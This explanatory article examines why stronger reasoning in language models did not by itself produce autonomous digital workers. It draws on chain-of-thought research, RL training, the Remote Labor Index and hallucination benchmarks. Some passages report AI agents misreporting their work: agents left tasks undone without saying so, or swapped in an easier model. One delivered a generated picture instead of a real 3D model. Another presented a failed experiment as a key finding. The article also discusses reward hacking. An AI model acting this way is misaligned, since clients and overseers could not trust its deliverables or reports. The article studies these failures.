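# Why better reasoning did not by itself turn AI models into autonomous workers

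## What added deliberation was expected to deliver

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out a long stretch of intermediate reasoning before it answers or acts. It learns to do this through reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial, error and reward. OpenAI announced the first prominent reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and other developers soon followed. Researchers call the written reasoning a chain of thought, and the computing power used to produce it test-time compute. A plainer word for the reasoning is deliberation, and it requires extra computation every time somebody uses the model.

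Scores on hard exams in mathematics, science and programming jumped with o1. Some forecasters had expected longer deliberation to help turn chatbots into autonomous digital workers, AI systems that an employer could assign a remote job, like a new employee, without supervising them continuously. But the share of real jobs that AI systems completed unaided was low at first and rose later than the exam scores.

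### Answering with and without deliberation

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. To choose each token, the model passes everything written so far through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer does many calculations in parallel, but the number that can happen in sequence depends on the number of layers, which does not grow when the question gets harder. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) describes this as the difference between parallel and serial computation. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, does a vast amount of parallel computation but only a little serial computation unless it writes intermediate steps. Each written token becomes input for the next pass, so the model can build on results it has written down. According to *Ceiling of a Task* (2026), writing intermediate steps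 is the only way a transformer can gain depth.

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that, without a chain of thought, a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can solve only problems in a small class called AC⁰, roughly those that a circuit of fixed depth can handle. With T written steps, it can solve anything that a circuit of T logic gates can. One task outside AC⁰ is working out where every card in a deck ends up after a long series of shuffles. In the experiments for *Ceiling of a Task*, small transformers trained on problems of this kind were right every time with a chain, at every input length, and fell to chance when the researchers erased it. However, the theorem does not guarantee that a model will write the right steps, and the steps do not supply facts that the model lacks.

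People got models to deliberate before anyone trained them for it. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put a few worked examples before the question. In one, a man has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three. An ordinary prompt included only the answer, 11, but theirs also included the steps: two cans of three make six, and five plus six makes 11. The model was then asked how many apples a cafeteria had if it started with 23, used 20 and bought six more. It wrongly answered 27 after the ordinary prompt and correctly answered 9 after the prompt with the steps. According to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the method raised accuracy on GSM8K, a collection of school word problems, from 16% to 47%.

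Wei and colleagues also tried to find out why writing out the steps improved accuracy. When they had the model write a row of dots instead, accuracy barely changed from the baseline, so extra tokens alone were not the cause. Asking for the reasoning after the answer did not help either. The gain was largest on the hardest problems and tiny or negative on problems with a single step. They also read 50 chains that had led one model to wrong answers. A little under half were almost right, with a slip in arithmetic or one step missing. The rest contained major errors of understanding or coherence.

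### Training on answers that a program can check

Asking an ordinary model to think for longer soon stops improving its answers, but reinforcement learning changed that. OpenAI gave only an outline of o1's training, while the Chinese company DeepSeek published its own training method, which is simple at its core, in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

The trainers take a question with a known answer and have the model write 16 attempts. A program then checks each one, by comparing the final number with the correct one or by running the submitted code against test cases. Every attempt i receives a reward rᵢ, which the method converts into an "advantage", a measure of how the attempt did relative to its group:

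Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those in attempts with a negative advantage less likely, without grading the intermediate steps. If four of the 16 attempts are correct, and the only score is 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct attempt then has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

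With this training, DeepSeek's experimental model, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an exam for the strongest high-school mathematicians in the United States. Its answers grew longer as training went on, without anyone asking for this, and it began to stop, write "wait" and go back over a step.

This training depends on a reliable way to check the model's answers. DeepSeek chose not to use a second neural network to score reasoning problems, because a model in training tends to find ways to get high scores from such a network without doing the task, which is known as reward hacking. For work such as writing, where no dependable rule exists, the company relied on human-annotated examples and ran reinforcement learning for only a few hundred steps. It also did little reinforcement learning on software engineering, where each check takes a long time, and reported no huge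 improvement there over its earlier model.

### What o1 gained, and where it did not

*Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI's launch post for o1, compared the new model with GPT-4o, the company's existing general-purpose model, and with o1-preview, an early version of o1 that OpenAI released the same day. The comparison included GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions written to test PhD-level expertise, and problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site.

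| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, % correct | 9.3 | 44.6 | 74.4 |
| Codeforces, percentile among human competitors | 11 | 62 | 89 |
| GPQA Diamond, % correct | 50.6 | 73.3 | 77.3 |
| – physics | 59.5 | 89.4 | 92.8 |
| – chemistry | 40.2 | 59.9 | 64.7 |
| – biology | 61.6 | 65.9 | 69.2 |

(Elsewhere in the post, OpenAI gives GPT-4o's AIME score as 12%, which makes little difference to the comparison.) Using more computation improved accuracy further. Taking the most common answer among 64 attempts raised o1's AIME score to 83%, and picking from 1,000 attempts with a learned scoring function raised it to 93%.

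Physics scores rose by 33 points, but biology scores rose by fewer than eight. OpenAI didn't explain the difference, though a plausible explanation is that physics questions more often require a long derivation, while biology questions more often depend on factual knowledge. The company cautioned that beating PhD holders on GPQA did not make o1 more capable than a PhD in all respects.

In one test without an answer key, OpenAI had human trainers compare unlabelled responses from o1-preview and GPT-4o to difficult, open-ended prompts. The trainers preferred o1-preview by a large margin in data analysis, coding and mathematics, but they did not prefer it on some natural language tasks. OpenAI concluded that the model did not suit every use.

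Acting requires more than answering questions. An agent is a model run in a loop with tools, such as a web browser or a command line, so that it can take many actions towards a goal without a person approving each one. The scaffold is the software around the model that supplies its tools, memory and instructions, and sometimes a second model as critic. METR, a nonprofit that measures how much AI systems can do on their own, tested o1-preview as an agent before its release. OpenAI's *o1 system card* reports that o1-preview did worse than the best public models in a basic scaffold. It wrote sensible plans and gave good advice, but it struggled to use tools and respond to their output. After METR adapted the scaffold, the agent performed as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model without this kind of training.

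That result is best read as a lower bound on what the models could do. METR had access to them for about two weeks at most, judged that few of the failures reflected fundamental limits, and said it could not confidently put an upper bound on their abilities. In OpenAI's tests of agents, some runs passed the automatic grader, but staff who read the transcripts found that the agents had left major parts of the task undone without saying so. In several of these runs, the agent had set up an easier AI model in place of the one the instructions named.

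### A forecast with three parts

Three months before o1 was released, *Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024) set out what it would take to get from a chatbot to a "drop-in remote worker", his term for an autonomous digital worker. Leopold Aschenbrenner had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team and then founded an investment firm focused on artificial general intelligence (AGI), so both his money and his reputation depended on the thesis. Axios (2024), in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*, called the essay a useful synthesis of Silicon Valley thinking that relied on lots of speculation and projection.

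Aschenbrenner thought existing models already had most of the raw intelligence but were "hobbled" in obvious ways, and he named three things to fix.

The first was onboarding. He compared GPT-4 to a smart new hire who arrived five minutes ago and has not read the company's documents, met the team or looked at the code. An employer might be able to brief the model properly if it had a very long context window, which is the amount of text a model can take into account at once.

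Longer deliberation came second. He estimated that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute and that GPT-4 could use only a few hundred tokens coherently, equivalent to a few minutes of human thought. Millions of tokens would correspond to months of work. He guessed that a small amount of reinforcement learning might teach a model to plan and catch its own errors.

The last was full use of a computer: joining video calls, sending messages, and working in the same applications as everyone else.

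With all three in place, and perhaps a somewhat better underlying model, he expected that by 2027 an agent could work independently for weeks and deliver a finished project. He also thought the economic gains might come suddenly. Partial systems take a lot of tedious work to fit into a business, whereas a complete remote worker could start right away, and it might arrive before firms had made full use of earlier systems. But he wrote that the error bars were large and that the field might end up with "merely expert chatbots, rather than expert coworkers".

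So even an optimist counted deliberation as only one item of three. He was largely right about that item, and reinforcement learning did much of what he had guessed it might. His conversion of tokens into working time holds up less well. Late in R1-Zero's training, DeepSeek let single attempts run to 65,536 tokens, which at his rate of 100 tokens a minute is about eleven hours of thinking, though most responses were far shorter. Yet the finished R1 could not use a search engine or a calculator, and it could not have taken on a day's office work.

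### Doubts at the time

Trent Kannegieter replied to Aschenbrenner in August 2024 with *AI Timelines and National Security*. Kannegieter asserted that language models cannot reason, citing GPT-4's failures at arithmetic with five-digit numbers and the models' low scores on abstract puzzles. The o1 results, which appeared within six weeks, made this part of the reply look outdated.

The other objections did not depend on that one. Kannegieter pointed out that much expertise has never been written down, and that some experts could not write theirs down if they tried. A model with access to tools may still lack the judgement to pick the right tool or the right piece of information. A chain of thought helps only if the model asks the right sub-questions and answers each correctly. If an AI researcher invents even a small share of its findings and then builds on them, its later work soon has no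 sound basis.

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, published a more precise version of the doubt in 2025, after reasoning models had proved effective. It argued that reinforcement learning, the method used to train these models, needs many rewards and so works best where answers are easy to check. Reasoning models should therefore become superhuman first at "pure reasoning tasks", where the training text holds plenty of relevant information and a program can easily verify solutions. Epoch put the chance at roughly three in five that by the end of 2027 an AI would outdo top human mathematicians at proving arbitrary theorems. It expected reliable agents that operate a computer to come significantly later.

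The essay's example is video editing. Anyone can find instructions for the software online, but the sense of whether a cut looks right is hardly written down anywhere. A model cannot easily learn it by trial and error, because each trial needs a slow and expensive human opinion. Epoch AI suspected that most economically valuable tasks are like this. But it thought the gains might extend beyond formal proof to legal writing and financial modelling, where a good judge can recognise quality. The benefit of better reasoning therefore depends heavily on how far skills learned on checkable problems carry over to other work and how many kinds of work people can make checkable, neither of which was known in 2025.

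### One missing piece, or several

One argument in these forecasts, the missing-piece argument, is that AI lacks a single ingredient and will suddenly become much more useful once it has it. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, made a similar argument in Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*. He described reasoning as the last of three components of AGI, after transformers and scaled-up pre-training, and said the fundamentals were now in place.

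The rival idea is that useful work depends on complementary skills, which are more useful together than apart. If so, improving one skill helps only as far as the others allow.

On that second view, there is always some bottleneck, a skill or input so lacking that improving the others changes little, and fixing one exposes the next. The current bottleneck can be hard to identify at the time. *35 thoughts about AGI and 1 about GPT-5*, a post from around GPT-5's release in 2025, lists memory, continuous learning, judgement and insight as candidates, but concludes only that "I dunno what's missing, but something is".

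Five bottlenecks account for many of the concrete failures of AI models in autonomous work. Sometimes the model lacks a piece of knowledge that more reasoning cannot supply. Verification may be unreliable, so that neither the model nor anything around it can tell good work from bad. Long jobs run into the limits of context and memory. Many tasks are underspecified, because the written instructions leave out requirements that decide whether the result is acceptable. In work with many steps, errors compound because each step builds on earlier mistakes.

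## Paid freelance projects: the Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) tests whether AI agents can do freelance work from start to finish. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organisation, built it with Scale AI, which supplies training data and tests for AI models. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes the test. Professionals have already completed every project in it, usually for paying clients, so it measures the gap between exam scores and finished jobs unusually directly.

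### How the index works

The team hired 358 experienced freelancers through Upwork, an online marketplace, and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. After discarding unsuitable samples and adding a few dozen projects from elsewhere, they had 240 projects. Each consists of a written brief, the input files and the deliverable the professional produced. The agent receives the brief and the input files.

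The professionals spent an average of 28.9 hours on a project, and the average price was $633. A few very large jobs raise these averages, and the medians are 11.5 hours and $200. Together the projects total more than 6,000 hours of work worth about $144,000. They come from 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, and the largest groups include video and animation, 3D modelling, graphic design, audio, architecture and game development.

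Mazeika and colleagues left out jobs that require a team, conversations with the client or a long wait to see whether the work succeeded, which makes the test easier than freelance work as a whole. But they made it harder by also leaving out content writing, much of which AI could already do, and back-end programming, which judges could not easily inspect in a web browser. Because of these exclusions, the score is not an estimate of the share of all remote work that AI can do.

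Three trained people compare the AI's deliverable with the professional's and judge whether the AI's satisfies the brief at least as well, so that a reasonable client would accept it. The majority decides, and the automation rate is the share of projects that pass. The team adopted this single overall judgement after trying detailed checklists, because a design could satisfy every item and still look amateurish.

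The judges agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but because almost every deliverable failed, two judges who each rejected 97% at random would agree about as often. It's more reassuring that the team rechecked every deliverable that passed, and that a check of 50 randomly chosen projects found no work that the judges had wrongly rejected.

### Near zero in October 2025

Manus, a commercial product, performed best of the first six agents, with an automation rate of 2.5%, or six projects out of 240. Three of the other agents ran on models that Epoch AI had also tested on GPQA Diamond and mock versions of the AIME mathematics exam.

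| Model | Mock AIME, % | GPQA Diamond, % | RLI automation rate, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 91 | 86 | 1.7 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 84 | 87 | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 78 | 82 | 2.1 |

The important result is the gap between the models' mathematics scores and their automation rates. The model with the best mathematics score had the lowest automation rate of the three, but the difference is a single project, which is too small to be meaningful.

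Good scores on practical tests, like good scores on exams, did not mean that a model could complete a freelance project. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* reports that the model scored 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.5* reports a score of 61.4% on OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer tasks, but the median OSWorld task takes a person only about two minutes.

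Mazeika and colleagues sorted the judges' written reasons from about 400 evaluations into four groups. Some deliverables had several faults, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Fault | Share of deliverables | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% | Childlike drawings made of basic shapes |
| Incomplete work | 35.7% | An 8-second video in place of an 8-minute one |
| Corrupted files | 17.6% | Empty files, or files in an unusable format |
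| Inconsistencies | 14.8% | A house that looks different in each 3D view |

Many of these faults have little to do with difficult reasoning. For example, anyone who played the video would notice that it was far too short. Mazeika and colleagues say many failures happened because agents could not check their work and fix the mistakes, especially in architecture, games and websites, where checking means looking at the result or using it. The few successes were mostly in sound editing, logos and advertisements, written reports, and code for interactive charts.

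The agents also worked under poor conditions. Computer-use sessions lasted an hour by default, and the average deliverable cost only $2.34 to generate, although the limit was $30. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, a review for Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) judged that these first runs probably understated the models' abilities. But even after the team extended the time limit considerably and installed more software, Anthropic's newer Opus 4.5 automated only about 4% of projects, so the original set-up can't have been the main obstacle.

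### The rise to 15.8%

In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 automated 6.3% of projects, and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 automated 8.3% and 15.8%. The previous best was 4.17%, from Opus 4.6.

Early coverage, including *Import AI 464* (Clark, 2026), gave Fable 5 a slightly higher rate of 16.1%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that the judges could evaluate only 218 of the 240 projects before the US government restricted access to the model. If Fable 5 had failed the other 22 projects, its rate would have been 14.6%, still well ahead of the other models.

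Scale Labs' public leaderboard, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, gives no margins of error. If the projects were a random sample of similar work, the margin for Fable 5 would run from roughly 11% to 20%. Its lead over GPT-5.5 is therefore unlikely to be luck, but the gap between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 is only five projects and could be. Newer models do not always score higher. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 1.25%, half of what Manus scored at the start.

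Fable 5 still led the index in late July, and no scores appear to be public for models released since. The newer models would probably do better. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch post for its September 2026 model, reports that the model scores 95.9% on BenchCAD, a test of computer-aided design, compared with 67.5% for Fable 5.

### An apartment, from brief to defect

One of the public projects shows where the work goes wrong. The client wants three designs for an existing bathroom, with a wall-hung toilet in a marked position, and six furniture layouts for the whole apartment. The inputs are a scanned floor plan in metric units, photographs of the bathroom and some extra measurements.

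For each bathroom design, the client wants at least three realistic images, called renders, and the 3D file they were made from. The client also wants a clean, scaled tracing of the floor plan, and drawings for the lighting, electrical outlets, floor finishes and toilet installation. Furniture sizes have to be in feet and inches. The freelancer reported spending 22 hours on the project.

A designer would normally trace the plan to scale, build the room in 3D software, add fixtures and materials, and then render the images. GPT-5.5 instead used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, and the 3D model it delivered was a misshapen block without textures. A client who saw only the picture might have been happy with it, but would have discovered the problem when they asked to move the sink or when a builder opened the file.

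Of the three new AI models, Fable 5 produced the most accurate floor plan and the most detailed 3D model. But the Center for AI Safety said that none of the three Fable 5 deliverables it displayed would pass as finished work. For another of these deliverables, the client wanted an engagement ring redrawn with a marquise-cut stone instead of an emerald-cut one. Fable 5's version was much better than those of earlier models, but on close inspection the prongs were crude and rounded.

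All three models ran with extended reasoning settings, so too little reasoning probably doesn't explain these defects. GPT-5.5 could generate a convincing image of a bathroom but could not build the room in 3D software.

### Longer projects did not fail more often

When the Center grouped the projects by how long the professional had taken, agents' success rates were flat or rose slightly with length. By contrast, time horizons, which rate a model by the length of human task it can complete, are based on the expectation that agents fail more often on longer jobs because there are more chances to go wrong.

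Whether the models can complete a project seems to depend more on the type of work than on the amount. They still cannot do some work that a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music or playtesting a real-time game, but they can finish other work in minutes, including digital art and code that would take a person hours.

Results on another benchmark, OSWorld 2.0, support the opposite conclusion. It is the successor to the computer-use test on which Sonnet 4.5 did well, and its median task length is about 1.6 hours. Clark reports that Opus 4.8 fully completed 20.6% of the tasks and that performance dropped sharply as they grew longer. The agents struggled most when they had to track many items, recover hidden information or adapt to changed requirements.

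The two results are probably compatible. OSWorld 2.0 consists of workflows on a computer, many of them office work, so a longer task usually means more to keep track of. RLI mixes very different trades, and whether a model can do 3D modelling at all may affect its results more than how many hours a project takes. Within each trade, longer projects could still be harder for models. RLI can't settle this, because even Fable 5 passed fewer than 40 projects, spread over many kinds of work, and the freelancers reported the working times themselves.

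### An automated judge that was too generous

Human judging is slow and expensive, so the Center built an automated judge from a frontier model. This agent opened the AI's and the professional's deliverables in real applications, inspected both and decided whether a client would accept the AI's work. The team then adjusted a single threshold so that, across four earlier agents, the automated judge accepted about the same share of projects as human judges had, roughly 3%.

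The same judge then graded two models that had played no part in this adjustment.

| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

For GPT-5.5, this is the difference between 15 projects and about 43. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 would be a perfect match), so it can help track relative progress, but it can't measure how much work is good enough.

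The Center's explanation is that judging requires the same skills as the work. To catch the fake bathroom render, a judge has to open the 3D project and examine the geometry, and a model that can't operate the software reliably won't do that. This is plausible, but the Center did not test it by giving a judge better software skills. The threshold could also contribute, because it came from earlier work with glaring faults, and newer models may have improved the look of their work faster than its quality.

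Either way, this limits how far developers can extend the training behind reasoning models to such work. A developer who used this judge to check work during training would reward many deliverables that no client would accept, including some with faked images.

### A second model as critic

Agents tend to overrate their own work, so the Center added a second agent as a critic for the July runs. After the worker finished, the critic opened the files, took screenshots and compared the work with the brief, as a demanding client would. The worker then revised the deliverable until the critic accepted it or the money ran out.

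The Center reports that the critic improved results and made larger budgets more useful, but it has not published scores with and without the critic, so the size of the gain is unknown. In the 2025 runs, Sonnet 4.5 was instructed to inspect its own output with screenshots, and it still passed only 2.1% of projects. The comparison is loose because much else changed, but it suggests that telling a model to check its work is not enough.

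A model can be a useful critic of a piece of work and still be an unreliable judge of whether to accept it. A critic helps whenever it finds one real fault, such as a missing drawing or a video that stops early, but a judge must notice every serious fault before it can safely accept the work. A model's criticism can therefore raise quality, but the client still needs someone competent to check the result.

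### Several changes at once

The rise from 2.5% to 15.8% does not measure the improvement in the models alone, and still less the effect of better reasoning. The Center changed most of the set-up too:

| | First runs, 2025 | New runs, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit | 1 hour by default for computer-use sessions | Up to 24 hours |
| Spending limit per project | $30 | $50, or $150 for Fable 5 |
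| Scaffold | Manus and ChatGPT agent as sold; Scale AI's computer-use scaffold or the open-source OpenHands for the rest | Claude Code or Codex CLI, the developers' own coding agents, with computer use added |
| Critic | None | A separate agent |

The new machines also had more than 30 professional applications and, where a task needed it, a powerful graphics processor. The Center has not published results for the 2025 models on these machines, so it is unclear how much of the rise came from the new set-up.

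The comparison between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 is cleaner, because both ran in Claude Code with a critic. Fable 5 had three times the budget, but mainly because each token cost more. Most of the near-doubling in score is therefore probably due to the model. But Fable 5 may also have had better vision, software skills or judgement, and RLI can't separate these from better reasoning.

Reasoning improved over the same period. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of advanced mathematics problems, GPT-5 scored 22% and Fable 5 scored 87.8%. Better reasoning may have contributed to the July results, but a model that could solve most of those problems still failed five out of six freelance projects.

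If every Fable 5 run reached its $150 spending limit, each accepted project would cost about $950, more than the average price of the human work. Actual spending was presumably lower, since the Center set the limit so that most projects would finish below it. But a client would also have to pay someone to review the deliverables, because only about one in six was good enough to accept.

### What self-contained projects leave out

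Brand and Burnham's main criticism is about what a high score would mean. They compared RLI with two other benchmarks of economically valuable work, GDPval and APEX-Agents, as of February 2026.

| | RLI | GDPval | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Center for AI Safety and Scale AI | OpenAI | Mercor |
| Tasks | 240 past freelance projects | 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, written by experts | 480 tasks in investment banking, consulting and corporate law, written by experts |
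| Usual output | Multimedia files | Office documents | Text answers |
| Average human time | 29 hours | 7 hours | 2 hours |
| Grading | People compare the work with a professional's | People compare the work with a professional's | An AI model applies a checklist |
| Best score | 4% | 74% | 30% |

Human working time does not predict these scores either. Models did much better on GDPval's tasks, which take people about seven hours, than on APEX-Agents' tasks, which take about two. The comparison is rough because the grading differs and APEX-Agents revised its tasks to make them harder for models. APEX-Agents also mixes the relevant files with duplicates and unrelated projects, while GDPval provides only the files the agent needs.

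GDPval scores have since risen, but the gains may be smaller than they appear. On a Mercor leaderboard, the top models score 79% to 86% on the public tasks but 58% to 65% on Mercor's extension of the benchmark. The new tasks may be harder, or developers may have tuned their models to the public ones.

All three benchmarks give the agent one set of written instructions and grade one delivery. Employees ask questions, receive feedback, and work within company policies that aren't in any brief. Brand and Burnham therefore expect that people would keep these jobs even if agents scored almost perfectly, but would spend less time producing work and more time delegating and checking it, much as programmers already do.

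This criticism limits what a high score could prove but makes the low scores more telling. The RLI team made sure that each brief contained everything needed to complete the project, and the first agents were told not to ask questions. Missing requirements and office politics therefore can't explain most of the failures. The agents could not reliably produce the work, or could not tell that their work was bad.

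Epoch AI has since tested models on messier tasks from its own office, including graphic design and research planning. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. If a person had submitted the work, Epoch would have rejected it or sent it back on every task. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models with a token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented the failures as a key finding about those models' abilities. Epoch had removed another task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right the first time. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.

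## Factual questions: thinking longer without the knowledge

The freelance briefs in the Remote Labor Index contained everything needed to complete the projects. Much other work depends on facts that a worker must already know or look up, such as the wording of a law. Thinking longer helps a model work out what follows from the facts it has, but it cannot produce an arbitrary fact that the model never learned.

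### Working out an answer and recalling one

A model can find the prime factors of 8,633 by trying one prime number after another until it reaches 89, which goes in exactly 97 times. It needs no information beyond the number itself, and it can check its answer by multiplying. It can't work out an obscure person's birthday this way, because nothing about a name points to a date, and it has no way to check a guess such as 15 June. If the birthday never appeared in the training text, thinking longer does not help the model choose among the 365 possible dates.

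*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of a question that a model could answer by reasoning and one that it could not. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, the ordinary language model DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The question is hard partly because the model receives the word as tokens, such as D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than as letters. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 reliably found the one D by spelling out the word and checking each letter. But when asked for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation, R1 invented one and dated it to 2005 at Harvard, though the real dissertation is from 2001.

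The difference goes back to pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. A model can learn to spell one word from patterns in others, but birthdays follow no pattern, so it has to memorize each one separately. Einstein's appears in the training text many times, while a private person's might appear once, in an obituary, or never. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under simplified assumptions, a pretrained model's error rate on such facts is at least about the share of them that appear exactly once in training. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least 20% wrong. The proof covers models that have only been pretrained, and later training can teach a model to admit that it doesn't know.

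Deliberation does help with recall in one important case, when a model has stored a fact but fails to retrieve it immediately. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys* (2026) tested 13 models and separated the facts that each could recall directly from those it could recall only with thinking. Deliberation can sometimes recover a fact that looked missing, much as people remember a name after going through the alphabet. The paper also found a few facts that models could recall directly but not with thinking on.

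### o3 answered more questions and made more mistakes

In April 2025, OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, two successors to o1. In their system card, a report on safety tests, OpenAI (2025) compared all three models on two sets of factual questions. SimpleQA has more than 4,000 questions with short answers, such as the years in which the Mexican general Santa Anna was vice president. PersonQA, an internal test, asks for publicly available facts about people. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, could not find more details about it.

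OpenAI measured how often each model answered correctly and how often it hallucinated, which means giving a plausible but false answer.

| Test and measure | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, accuracy | 47% | 49% | 20% |
| SimpleQA, hallucination rate | 44% | 51% | 79% |
| PersonQA, accuracy | 47% | 59% | 36% |
| PersonQA, hallucination rate | 16% | 33% | 48% |

On PersonQA, o3 gave more correct answers than o1 but hallucinated twice as often. OpenAI attributed this to o3 making more claims overall, so that it was both right and wrong more often. The figures fit this explanation. If both rates are shares of all questions, o1 left 37% unanswered and o3 only 8%. The extra answers added 12 percentage points to accuracy and 17 to the hallucination rate.

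OpenAI had expected o4-mini to do badly on factual questions, because smaller models have less knowledge of the world. Its results show that a model can know much less than another and still nearly match it in other abilities. METR estimated that o3 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, and that o4-mini had the same chance on tasks that take about an hour and a quarter. Yet o4-mini answered fewer than half as many SimpleQA questions correctly as o3.

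o3 and o1 differ in more than how long they think, so the comparison does not show that thinking longer causes hallucinations. OpenAI said it needed more research to understand the results. A few months later, the company reported that GPT-5 hallucinated less than earlier models, "especially when reasoning".

### Why a model guesses

A model that doesn't know a fact could say so. Kalai and colleagues, three of whom were at OpenAI, argue that models guess instead because developers train and select them with tests that reward guessing.

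Most tests award one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Let p be the probability that the model's best guess is correct. The expected score for guessing is then

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

and the score for "I don't know" is 0. Guessing is therefore better whenever p is above zero, however small it is. A model that guesses birthdays at random has a 1 in 365 chance each time. Over 3,650 questions, it can expect about ten points, while a model that honestly declines gets none. The guesser looks more accurate, although it has also told users about 3,640 falsehoods.

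A penalty for errors changes this. If a wrong answer costs L points, the expected score for guessing is p − L(1 − p), which is above zero only when

p > L / (1 + L)

If a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses three and abstaining scores zero, a model that is 80% sure should answer, because its expected score is 0.8 − 3 × 0.2 = +0.2. At 60% it should abstain, because answering would score 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6 on average. The two choices are equal at 75%, and abstaining is better below that. (The 2025 paper misprints the penalty for this threshold as 2.) With a penalty of one point the threshold is 50%, and with nine points it is 90%.

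Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks, including GPQA and SWE-bench, graded answers as simply right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". Similarly, in the reinforcement learning DeepSeek used for R1, an attempt that ended in "I don't know" earned no more for accuracy than a wrong one. A reward like this might help explain why o3 made more claims than o1, but OpenAI has not published enough about o3's training to tell.

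OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post that accompanied the paper, compares two small reasoning models on SimpleQA and shows how much the scoring rule matters. The last two rows apply the penalties above to OpenAI's figures.

| | o4-mini | GPT-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Declined to answer | 1% | 52% |
| Points per 100 questions, penalty of 1 | −51 | −4 |
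| Points per 100 questions, penalty of 3 | −201 | −56 |

o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy than the newer model, but it scores far worse if wrong answers carry any serious penalty. The newer model's advantage comes almost entirely from declining to answer, and even it would have scored higher under such a penalty by declining every question.

Neither model was told about a penalty for wrong answers, which could explain why they guessed. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested this by adding the scoring rule to each SimpleQA question they gave to four leading reasoning models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5). The models declined more often as the penalty for errors rose. But under rules equivalent to penalties of three and nine points, all four still scored below zero, worse than a program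 that always answers "I don't know". Telling models about the penalty therefore doesn't fully undo the habit of guessing that badly designed tests may have taught them.

The researchers also tried a simple remedy in which each model answered a question twice, independently, and declined to answer if it judged that the two answers disagreed. This works because a model tends to repeat a fact it has stored, while its made-up answers vary. DeepSeek-V3, for instance, gave three different dates when asked three times for Kalai's birthday. When the questions did not state the scoring rule, the remedy reduced errors but lowered accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. With the rule stated, it improved scores for every model at every penalty. Extra computation can therefore help a model detect that it lacks a fact, even when it can't supply the answer.

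### A test with a penalty

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a benchmark that penalises wrong answers. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe its 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, science and the humanities. One asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The models have no access to search or other tools, and the instructions tell them to answer only if they are confident. The score is

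100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

so it runs from −100 to 100, and a wrong answer costs as much as a correct one earns. Declining costs nothing.

At launch in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero. The best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy, at 39%, but on the questions it did not get right, it gave a wrong answer 81% of the time instead of declining or giving a partial answer, so its score was about −10. The much smaller Claude 4.5 Haiku got only 16% right but guessed so much less that it scored about −6.

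General ability did not predict these scores well. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which came out before o1 and was not trained to reason at length, scored higher than Kimi K2 Thinking, a newer reasoning model that was more capable overall.

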